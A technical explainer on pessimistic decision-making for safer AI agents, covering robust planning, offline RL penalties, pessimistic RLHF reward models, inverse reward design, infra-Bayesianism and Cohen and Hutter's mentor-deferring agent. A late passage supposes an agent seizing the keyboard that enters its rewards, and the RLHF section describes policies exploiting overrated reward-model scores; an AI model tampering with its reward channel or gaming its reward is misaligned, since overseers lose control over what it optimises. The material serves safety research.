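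The error is at least always in the safe direction, because breaking the links between states only adds possibilities to the uncertainty set. The value the planner calculates for a policy is therefore never higher than the policy's true worst case. For some kinds of uncertainty, the assumption is also accurate. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe the people around it only by a range of behaviour. Those people may act differently at each step and react to what the robot did before. Appel and Kosoy point out that a robust decision process is equivalent to a two-player game in which one player picks the actions and an opponent picks the distributions. Because the opponent can change tactics at every step, the game models a crowd fairly well but a set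 of wheels poorly.

Robust planning also needs a way to choose the uncertainty sets. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that the 2005 methods need transition probabilities that are roughly known everywhere. An agent could learn these only by visiting every state, including the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. Using very large sets does not solve the problem either. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their alternative takes the plausible set from a Bayesian agent's beliefs and does not need a finite list of states.

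### Letting the data set the size of the set

An agent can learn about dangerous states from records left by others, without visiting those states itself. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards and must choose a policy without further experiments. Hospital records and logs of human driving are typical sources of this data.

The record also determines how large each uncertainty set should be. If an action has succeeded in 60 of 100 recorded attempts, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts its true success rate within about 14 percentage points of 60%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 attempts the margin is 1.4 points, and with four it is 68 points, wide enough to include almost any success rate. The worst case is the lower end of the range, so the planner can subtract the margin from the estimate instead of searching the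 set. This acts as a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer recorded attempts.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why a penalty of this kind is necessary even for a single choice with no later consequences. Suppose a record covers 51 treatments. One has a true value of 1 and appears 400 times. The other 50 have a true value of 0 and appear once each. Every recorded result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good treatment is then accurate to about 0.05, but the highest of the other 50 estimates is about 2.2 on average. An agent that picks the treatment with the highest estimate therefore chooses a worthless one more than 99.9% of the time.

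Each estimate is right on average, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the values and to pick the best option, so it selects options whose noise was favourable. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. If the agent subtracts a penalty of 3/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of times the treatment appears, the good treatment scores about 0.85. A treatment that appears once then needs a recorded result above 3.85 to beat it, and the chance that any of the 50 has one is about 0.3%.

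For longer plans, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues starts at the last step and works back. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts the penalty Γ, limits the result to the range of possible rewards, and picks the best action. The penalty must satisfy one condition: with probability at least 1 − ξ, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action at once. The policy's shortfall from the best policy π* is then at most

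2 · Σ E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the sum runs over the steps h = 1 to H, and the average is over the states and actions that π* would encounter. If the record covers these well, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as much data halves it.

The bound contains no term for states and actions that the best policy avoids, however badly the record covers them. The case of a single choice shows why. Provided that the penalties are large enough,

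true value of the chosen action ≥ its estimate − its penalty
≥ estimate for the good action − penalty for the good action
≥ true value of the good action − 2 × penalty for the good action.

The first line holds because the penalty exceeds the error. The second holds because the agent chose the action with the highest penalised estimate, and the third uses the error bound again. The final bound doesn't include the penalty for the chosen action. In the example, the penalty for the good treatment is 0.15, so the agent loses at most 0.3, whether the record contains 50 other treatments or 5,000. This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent without a penalty, because any option with little data might look excellent by chance.

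The same argument works if the "good action" is any other action in the record. The agent is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best action that the record covers thoroughly, even if an ideal action is missing. It can also do better than the people who produced the record. If doctors gave a poor treatment 10,000 times and a good one 400 times, the agent would choose the good one.

For problems with a finite number of states and actions, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an explicit penalty proportional to H · log(HSA/δ)/√n, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of visits, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. An action that never appears gets the same penalty as one that appears once.

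Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any algorithm can perform in environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In the hardest of these environments, no algorithm can reduce the shortfall below a constant multiple of a sum like the one above but without its scaling factor. That factor, which is proportional to dH apart from a logarithm, measures how much room for improvement remains.

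The guarantee requires very little coverage, but the record must come from the environment in which the agent will act, and the recorded results must depend only on the recorded state and action. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong but didn't record how the patients looked, the drug will seem better than it is. More records will then shrink the penalty without correcting the error, as with the unmeasured poison in the burrito problem.

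Rare disasters are harder to handle. An action with a 0.5% chance of disaster has a 13% chance of appearing 400 times without one. Jin and colleagues assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so if a disaster loses 1,000 points, the designers have to scale up the penalty to match. With 400 records, the Hoeffding margin is then about 68 points, which makes even a well-tested action look terrible. If the designers leave the scale at 1, the planner may approve the risky action because its record is clean. The data don't show how bad an unseen outcome could be, so someone has to supply that figure.

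### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Chatbot developers face the same selection problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons cover only a small share of possible answers, so the reward model overrates some bad ones, and training steers the language model towards these. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model's behaviour close to that of a reference model.

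Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. They start from an ordinary reward model r. In each round a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and r picks the one it scores highest. They then adjust r to reduce the sum

(score of the picked answers) − (score of the reference model's answers) + β × (error in predicting human comparisons).

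The first two terms push down the scores of whatever r currently scores highest. The last term, weighted by β, stops r from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. The result is roughly the most pessimistic reward model that still explains the data. Assuming that the reward model can represent people's true reward function, Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy of the same type that the data cover. Their bound is much like that of Jin and colleagues.

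They tested the method on summarising online posts, using models with about a billion parameters. They measured how often another language model judged the summaries to be better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model produced very poor summaries, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model produced the best in the table. This second policy also moved much further from the reference model than either policy trained with a KL penalty, so distance from familiar behaviour was not harmful in itself. But it scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and the standard penalty, so pessimism replaced the KL penalty here without clearly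 improving on it. Combining the two did worse than using either alone.

The method did better in a second test, where the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3%, against 95.0% for the best alternative. In this test, the same program supplied the training preferences and scored the results, so the score measured the true goal.

The theorem covers policies that generate several answers and keep the best. It doesn't apply to either main result, because Xu and colleagues got both by training the language model directly against the reward model. In a test closer to the theorem's setting, which kept the best of 64 answers, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

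### Uncertainty about what the designer wants

A reward model learns from people's comparisons, but in many other systems an engineer writes the reward function by hand and the agent treats it as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wanted.

In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to cross dirt and grass, and she writes a reward function that favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot then comes to lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through it.

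Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote down for each type of terrain and w the weights she really wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at the task. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. The training environment contained no lava, so every possible weight on lava fits what Alice wrote equally well. The robot learns a good deal about how she values grass and dirt, but its beliefs about lava stay where they were in its prior.

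Uncertainty about the weight for lava does not protect the robot if it maximises expected reward. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes six steps and crosses one patch of lava, while the dirt route takes ten steps. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
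| Through the lava | 4 | 14 | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Along the dirt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot averages over the possible weights, it goes through the lava. The total reward is a weighted sum of terrain features, so its average over the possible weights equals the reward under the average weights. Here the average weight on lava is 0, so the robot plans as if it were certain that lava is harmless. It would make the same choice if the possible weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000. Under the max-min rule, it takes the dirt route in both cases. Averaging would keep the robot out of the lava only if unknown terrain were already bad on average under the prior.

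Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot drew a sample of possible weights from its posterior and chose the path with the best worst case over the sample. With a sensor that identified lava, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas the literal robot often drove into it. The method also worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the training behaviour it reasoned from depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

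The robot can find one set of weights that is worst for the whole path, or it can pick the worst weights afresh at every step. The second way is more cautious, for the same reason that the delivery robot was too cautious about its wheels, yet it worked considerably better in the experiments. The researchers suggest that the extra caution made up for a crude approximation of the posterior, since the robot had only a small sample of weights. A single sampled set protects the whole path only if it gives a low reward to every dangerous terrain, whereas planning step by step needs only some set in the sample that gives a low reward to the terrain at that step.

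Worst-case planning over rewards can pick a different action when the zero point of each reward function changes, even though only differences in reward matter. Suppose action A is worth 5 under one hypothesis and 3 under another, and action B is worth 2 and 4. The rule picks A, because its worst case is 3 and B's is 2. Measuring rewards relative to B doesn't change the difference between the actions under either hypothesis, but A is now worth +3 and −1 while B is worth 0 and 0, so the rule picks B.

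The designers therefore have to choose a reference point, which determines the robot's fallback behaviour. If they fix the value of the starting position at 0, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each path with the robot's typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

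They also acknowledge the method's limits. The robot avoids everything it has not seen, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that it should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also requires the true reward to be close to one that the robot considers. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would capture what Alice wants, and the worst case over these incorrect rewards might not penalise lava.

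### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

This last limit is the problem of realizability, which affects beliefs about the environment as well as beliefs about rewards. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent in the real world can hardly ever satisfy realizability. The world is far more complex than any model the agent can compute. It also contains the agent itself, and often other agents that are modelling that agent.

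Gelb gives the example of an agent that believes it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. By the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome it has just been seeing, but that outcome never appears in the next run. More data never fixes this, because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the pattern.

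For such cases, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework that allows incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what the agent will observe after each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M gives a set of distributions, M(a), for each action a, without specifying which one applies. Appel and Kosoy call an environment consistent with M if its true distribution lies in the set at every step, even if that distribution changes with the history. The agent values an action by its worst case over M(a), as in the max-min rule.

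A household robot could hold the hypothesis "the east corridor gets me to the kitchen at least 80% of the time, whatever people do". This can be true even if the robot has no correct model of anyone in the building. Realizability then requires only that the robot has some true partial description. The guarantee is only as strong as that description, so a robot whose only true hypothesis is "anything may happen" gets no useful guarantee.

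#### A bet against a good predictor

Gelb illustrates the gain with a wager. Omega, an agent that predicts people very well, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It chooses one and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, believes that his answer doesn't affect the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts.

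But Omega asks whichever question Bob will get wrong. Bob wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes in her set every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she might give, she would lose money on average under at least one member of the set. She refuses the bet because refusing is worth 0 under every member. If Omega were choosing at random, she would be giving up an average of 5 cents a round.

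#### Keeping to a plan

The max-min rule can lead an agent to abandon its own plan when information arrives in stages. For example, suppose the agent draws from the urn of 90 balls and wins if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent is told so and can then bet on red or black. Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning under every distribution in its set. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so it switches to red.

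The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording what the agent would have earned under each hypothesis in the cases that did not happen. If the urn contains b black balls, there are 60 − b yellow ones. The updated hypothesis keeps a credit of (60 − b)/90 for the yellow balls and adds b/90 for a bet on black, so the total is 2/3 whatever b is. A bet on red still has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Hypotheses with few black balls make black look bad after the news, but under those hypotheses the agent would probably have won with a yellow ball.

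#### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems in which actions do not change the state. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives 1 point 70% of the time, and the other gives 1 point 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives points more often, but none to whether the world is safe or risky, and it plans for the worse of those two worlds.

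| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian whose prior is right and does far better than one whose prior is badly wrong, but in mostly safe worlds it takes the worse arm almost every time. If these medians are typical of safe and risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian who expects 1% once the real chance of a risky world exceeds about 6%. The experiment is small, and the trap and the wrong prior were chosen to show the difference. It also gives the infra-Bayesian agent exactly the right two possibilities to plan for, so it tests protection against a wrong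 prior, not against a danger missing from the agent's hypotheses.

#### Regret bounds

An agent that always assumed the worst about everything would learn nothing, so the theory also needs guarantees about learning. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis promises. After T rounds, the regret for a hypothesis M is

T × (best worst-case reward under M) − (the agent's expected total reward),

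taken for the least favourable environment consistent with M. If this grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least what M promises. When several hypotheses are true, it reaches the most generous of their promises. The robot that holds the hypothesis about the east corridor will in the long run do at least as well as an 80% success rate, even if it started with many false hypotheses beside the true one.

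The benchmark is deliberately weak. Appel and Kosoy note that regret against the usual benchmark for adversarial problems, the best fixed choice in hindsight, can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first bounds for slot-machine problems in which each arm has an unknown set of distributions. For hypotheses described by Z numbers, regret grew in proportion to Z² and to the square root of T. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z, which matches the dependence in the ordinary theory. For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove regret of order

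H · √(S³AT),

apart from logarithms, when the total reward in an episode is limited to about 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, that is the difference between a factor of 1,000 and one of 10,000. The numbers are still large. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound says nothing until about 500,000 episodes have passed, because before that it exceeds the total reward available.

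No known algorithm achieves the new bound in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether one exists. Aryal and colleagues' agent runs, but its regret bounds are still linear.

The sublinear bounds also depend on a form of restart. In the slot-machine problems the same arms are available in every round, and in the decision processes each episode starts from the same state. The theorems therefore do not cover the two-world example, where one wrong action removes all later reward.

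## A pessimistic Bayesian agent that avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that gets a single run in an environment that may contain traps. Like a robust planner, it guards against the worst case over a set of plausible environments, but it takes that set from its posterior and can ask a mentor to act in its place. Their main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, and its designers don't have to know in advance which events would be disasters.

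In a small, unchanging environment, an agent can be careful by taking only actions that the mentor has already taken in the same state. But a robot in an office hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, and a route that was safe last month may not be safe today. Cohen and Hutter therefore let a world-model depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. They do not assume ergodicity, and although they assume realizability, the set of world-models can include every computable environment.

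### Planning over the most probable world-models

At each step, the agent updates its posterior and ranks its world-models from the most to the least probable. It goes down the list, adding up the probabilities, until the total exceeds a threshold β that the designers have set between 0 and 1. The world-models it has counted form its plausible set. The agent then follows the policy π with the highest value of

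min over ν in the plausible set of V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the discounted future reward that π would earn on average if world-model ν were true. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so a constant reward of 0.6 per step has a value of 0.6.

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach a dirty patch by crossing a mat or by going round through a corridor.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of crossing the mat | Value of the corridor |
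|---|---|---|---|
| Firm floor under the mat | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The mat slides a little | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The mat tangles in the wheels | 11% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Open shaft under the mat | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |

Crossing the mat has an expected reward of about 0.82, so an agent that maximises expected reward crosses it. With β at 80%, the plausible set contains the first two world-models, and the worst case for crossing is 0.8. With β at 95%, it contains three and the worst case is 0.7, so the robot still crosses. With β at 99%, it contains all four, and the robot takes the corridor. If the mentor later drives the robot over the mat without a fall, the posterior probability of the shaft drops to zero, and the robot will cross the mat whatever β is.

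The definition applies one world-model to a whole plan, so it would give the delivery robot's short route its true worst-case value of 7, whereas the robust Bellman equation gave 4.9. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating their agent takes the minimum again at every future step, so it can be more cautious than the agent they define.

### When the agent asks

Pessimism discourages an agent from trying anything new, so this agent learns about better behaviour mainly from its mentor. Besides its world-models, it has a set of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates their probabilities only when it asks the mentor, because it doesn't see what the mentor does at other times.

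To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their posteriors. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world. It then compares X with Y, the best worst-case value it can get by acting alone, and asks if

X > Y + Z,

where Z is a fresh random number above zero, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever Y is 0, which means that every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

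For the robot that plans to take the corridor, Y is 0.6. If it draws a pair of models in which the mentor would earn 0.9, it asks when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If such pairs have a total probability of 10%, and the mentor earns no more than 0.6 in all the others, the chance of asking at that step is 1.5%. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor is more likely to be able to do much better. Since X cannot exceed 1 and Z is above 1 half the time, this part of the rule makes the agent hand over at most half of the steps on average. The second part, the safety fallback, has no such limit.

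### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the chance of asking tends to zero. The second result doesn't limit the total number of requests. For example, if the chance at step t were 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely.

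The proof starts from the fact that, in Bayesian learning, a world-model either loses its posterior probability or ends up making nearly the same predictions as the truth about what the agent actually does. After enough time, every world-model in the plausible set is therefore accurate about the agent's usual behaviour, but they may all be wrong about behaviour it has not tried, including the mentor's.

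Suppose the mentor's policy stayed clearly better forever. The chance of asking would keep returning to some fixed level, so the agent would sooner or later ask the mentor at ten steps in a row, or a thousand, and would do so repeatedly. It would learn how the mentor's policy performs over stretches of that length and adopt the policy if it earned more. Any remaining advantage would have to come after every such stretch, where discounting makes it negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything more than 300 steps ahead adds less than 0.05 to the value.

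Both results compare what the agent earns with what the mentor would earn from the agent's current position, so they don't count the loss from any trap the agent has already entered. Any guarantee against entering traps has to come from the safety theorem.

The results also don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up. When Cohen and Hutter wrote the paper, they knew of no finite-time performance bound for environments this general, and traps rule out any regret bound against the best policy. In a forum post about the agent, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act by itself.

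### The precedent theorem

An event, in this theory, is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all those in which the robot has just driven over the edge of the stairwell. The event E happens when the latest action completes one of these histories. Let μ be the true environment and w(μ) its prior probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

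the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. The constant c_E depends on how complicated the event is. If E ever does happen, the mentor was probably the first to cause it, and a mentor who would never cause it makes it probable that it never happens at all.

The mentor only has to avoid causing the disaster. In other schemes, a person watches the agent and must recognise dangerous actions in time to block them. Someone who would never carry out a complicated series of steps that leads to disaster may still fail to notice an agent doing so.

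The proof uses μ_E, a copy of the true environment μ in which the reward is 0 forever once E happens. The agent's set of world-models contains both μ and μ_E, and c_E is the ratio of their prior probabilities, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

As long as E has not happened, the copy and the truth give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their posteriors by the same factor at every step, and the ratio between them stays at c_E no matter how long the agent operates safely.

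Suppose that the copy's posterior is greater than 1 − β. The plausible set covers more than β of the total probability, so everything outside it adds up to less than 1 − β, and the copy must be inside. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, because the copy gives no reward after E. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent follows that one. Otherwise, Y is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. The agent does not cause E itself in either case.

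The argument could still fail if the copy's posterior fell below 1 − β, which would require the true hypothesis's posterior to fall as well. A run of unlucky observations could cause this by favouring a false hypothesis, but the last step of the proof shows that the true hypothesis's posterior rarely falls far.

#### How far the truth's posterior can fall

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent gives equal probability to the coin being fair and to it landing heads 80% of the time. The agent's probability that the coin is fair falls to 38% after one head and rises to 71% after one tail. The reciprocals of these probabilities are 2.6 and 1.4. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the reciprocals average 2, which is the reciprocal of the initial 50%.

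This is true in general. After data x, the reciprocal of the truth's posterior is

B(x) / (w(μ) · P(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of the data under the truth and B(x) is their probability under the agent's whole mixture of hypotheses. To find the expected value after one more observation y, multiply each possible new value, B(xy)/(w(μ) · P(xy)), by the true probability of y and add up the results. That probability is P(xy)/P(x), so P(xy) cancels and leaves the sum of B(xy)/(w(μ) · P(x)). The terms B(xy) add up to B(x), which gives the present value again.

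Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and it behaves like a player's money in a fair game. A player who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, the player could profit on average by stopping at £100, and the game would not be fair. Doob's inequality generalises this result. It implies that, whatever policy the agent follows, the truth's posterior has at most a 1 in c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value.

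Choosing c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) completes the proof. Unless the true environment's posterior probability falls by that factor, the copy stays in the plausible set until E happens.

### The pessimism it takes

Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1%, c_E is 2^−20 (about one in a million), and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. With 99% probability, the truth's posterior never falls below a hundredth of its prior, or 0.0001. The copy's posterior then never falls below about 10^−10, so 1 − β must be about 10^−10, which makes β about 99.99999999%.

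A common kind of prior halves a world-model's probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Under such a prior, c_E is 2^−20 if describing the event and the switch to zero reward takes 20 more bits than describing the true world alone. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text, and longer descriptions require far more pessimism.

| Extra bits to describe the event | c_E | Required 1 − β |
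|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−3 | 10^−7 |
| 20 | 10^−6 | 10^−10 |
| 100 | 10^−30 | 10^−34 |
| 1,000 | 10^−301 | 10^−305 |

Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ) by letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised w(μ) from 1% to 90%, the required 1 − β would be 90 times larger. Letting the mentor act first would not change c_E, because nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish the copy from the truth.

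A β this close to 1 doesn't always require many observations. If each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under a rival, 34 observations reduce the rival's odds from even to below 10^−10. The agent can therefore become confident about the ordinary effects of familiar actions quite quickly. It cannot gain this confidence about an unprecedented event, good or bad, because the theorem applies equally to falling down a stairwell and finding a cure for a disease. Cohen himself doubts how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to be safe.

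The protection covers many events at once, because the proof fails only if the truth's posterior falls too far, and that condition is the same for every event. With the numbers above, there is a 99% chance that the agent respects precedent for all events with a c_E of 2^−20 or more, and the risk does not grow with the number of possible disasters. The designers therefore need only an upper limit on how complicated a disaster might be. They would not have to formally define Cohen's example of an event, "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

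Some useful caution may need much less pessimism. Suppose a person enters the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, and in another it depends on which keys someone presses. Both fit the past equally well. An agent that gives enough weight to the second has a reason to seize the keyboard, and even an undecided agent might do so to test which is right. A pessimistic agent with both world-models in its plausible set evaluates the seizure using the first, which predicts very dissatisfied operators and so a low reward. Cohen expects a far lower β to be enough here, because the agent only has to keep one fairly probable hypothesis in that set. He and Hutter argue for this informally and have not proved it.

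### Harms that the theorem does not prevent

The copy can protect the agent only if it is among the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter guarantee this by including every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, such as a number of steps polynomial in the length of the history. The copy has to simulate the true environment and check at every step whether E has happened. If the check is too slow for the limits, the theorem does not apply to E. Tighter limits make the agent easier to compute, but they cover fewer events and make it less likely that the true environment is among the world-models.

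Both main parts of the proof require realizability. Without it, the set contains no exact copy of the truth, so the martingale argument has no true hypothesis whose posterior it could keep high. A hypothesis close to the truth may be good enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

The requirement about rewards is easier to meet. The agent must believe that a reward of 0 is possible, but the rewards it receives must stay above some fixed positive number. Otherwise, the worst-case value of every policy might keep returning to 0, and the agent would then go on asking forever. Cohen points out that failing to meet this requirement would undermine only the performance results, since the safety proof never uses the lower limit.

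Delayed harm is a more serious gap. Suppose the robot knocks a tap open and the floor floods an hour later. The theorem still holds for the event "the floor is flooded". Once the water is there, any action would complete the event, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the robot calls the mentor. The mentor's next action then counts as the one that made the event happen. The same is true when an action with a small risk happens to turn out badly.

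Cohen responds by applying the theorem to a different event, "the agent takes an action that will lead to a flood with at least probability p". This event happens the moment the robot touches the tap. But a program that detects it has to predict the action's consequences, so the program may need more time than the limits allow or many more bits to describe.

Once an event has happened, the theorem offers no protection against that event. If the mentor breaks a vase and the robot still receives a reward afterwards, that refutes the copy in which a broken vase ends all reward. "A second vase breaks" is a separate event with its own copy, so enough pessimism would protect against that too. But each further breakage takes a slightly longer description, and after enough of them the agent will treat a broken vase as normal. Whether it then breaks vases depends on what its world-models predict about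 the rewards.

### An agent that differs from its mentor

As β approaches 1, the agent becomes unlikely ever to take an action the mentor would never take, provided a program can identify those actions quickly enough. But Cohen and Hutter found a simple case in which the agent does not become indistinguishable from the mentor.

At every step, the mentor tosses a fair coin and chooses "heads" or "tails" accordingly. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

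This is because the agent is guaranteed to eventually do at least as well as the mentor from every step onwards. Suppose the agent has just chosen tails. If it then alternated between heads and tails, it would choose each half the time, but the lower reward would come first and so count for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sequence starting from that tails would be worth about 0.737, less than the mentor's 0.75. To reach the mentor's level, the agent has to choose more heads than tails soon after every tails.

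An observer who keeps count will therefore become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor were making every choice, this would probably never happen. But the observer becoming 99% certain is a simple, unprecedented event, so by the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both theorems can be true only if the mentor usually makes the final toss. The agent's many extra heads bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and an ordinary toss by the mentor then brings the observer to that level.

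The result is harmless in this example, and Cohen and Hutter welcome it as a sign that the agent can outdo its mentor. But a harm that builds up gradually could arise the same way. If every pass of a floor polisher wears away a little of the surface, the agent could do nearly all the damage and the mentor could make the pass that breaks through. Designers who want the agent to closely resemble its mentor need a different method, such as the pessimistic imitation learner that Cohen (2023) developed on similar principles in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*.

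### Caution from a wider range of rewards

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar behaviour from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below.

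If there is a probability p that the reward will be −L from now on, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1), so an agent with L = 1,000 hands over once the probability of permanent disaster reaches about 0.2%. A larger L therefore has much the same effect as a β closer to 1.

Ebtekar and Cohen use a universal prior, which covers every environment that a program can simulate and favours short programs. They prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one has no probability of failure and doesn't involve w(μ). The earlier proof relies on a single copy of the true environment, whose posterior can shrink along with the true environment's.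 Under the universal prior, every world-model that fits the past has a copy in which disaster follows the event, and these copies together always keep a fixed share of the posterior.

The theorem also applies to repeated events, which the agent's own policy can cause for the nth time only if n · log²(n + 1), with logarithms to base 2, is greater than L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed to stop the agent from causing a first occurrence, the agent leaves the first 36 occurrences to its mentors.

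The agent can have several mentors, and at random moments it hands control to one of them for several steps to learn from them. This allows a finite-time guarantee, which the 2020 agent lacks. Among the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent is worse than its best mentor by any fixed amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). As before, the comparison starts from the agent's present position.

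The constants are so large that, with an L of 1,000, a discount factor of 0.99, one mentor and a w(μ) of 1%, the explicit bound on the agent's shortfall is uninformative until about 10^22 steps have passed. With the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse and the same discount factor, the mentor would control about 70% of the steps after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. Most of this mentor control is for learning. The safety rule hands control to the mentor for at most about 460,000 steps on average over the agent's lifetime.

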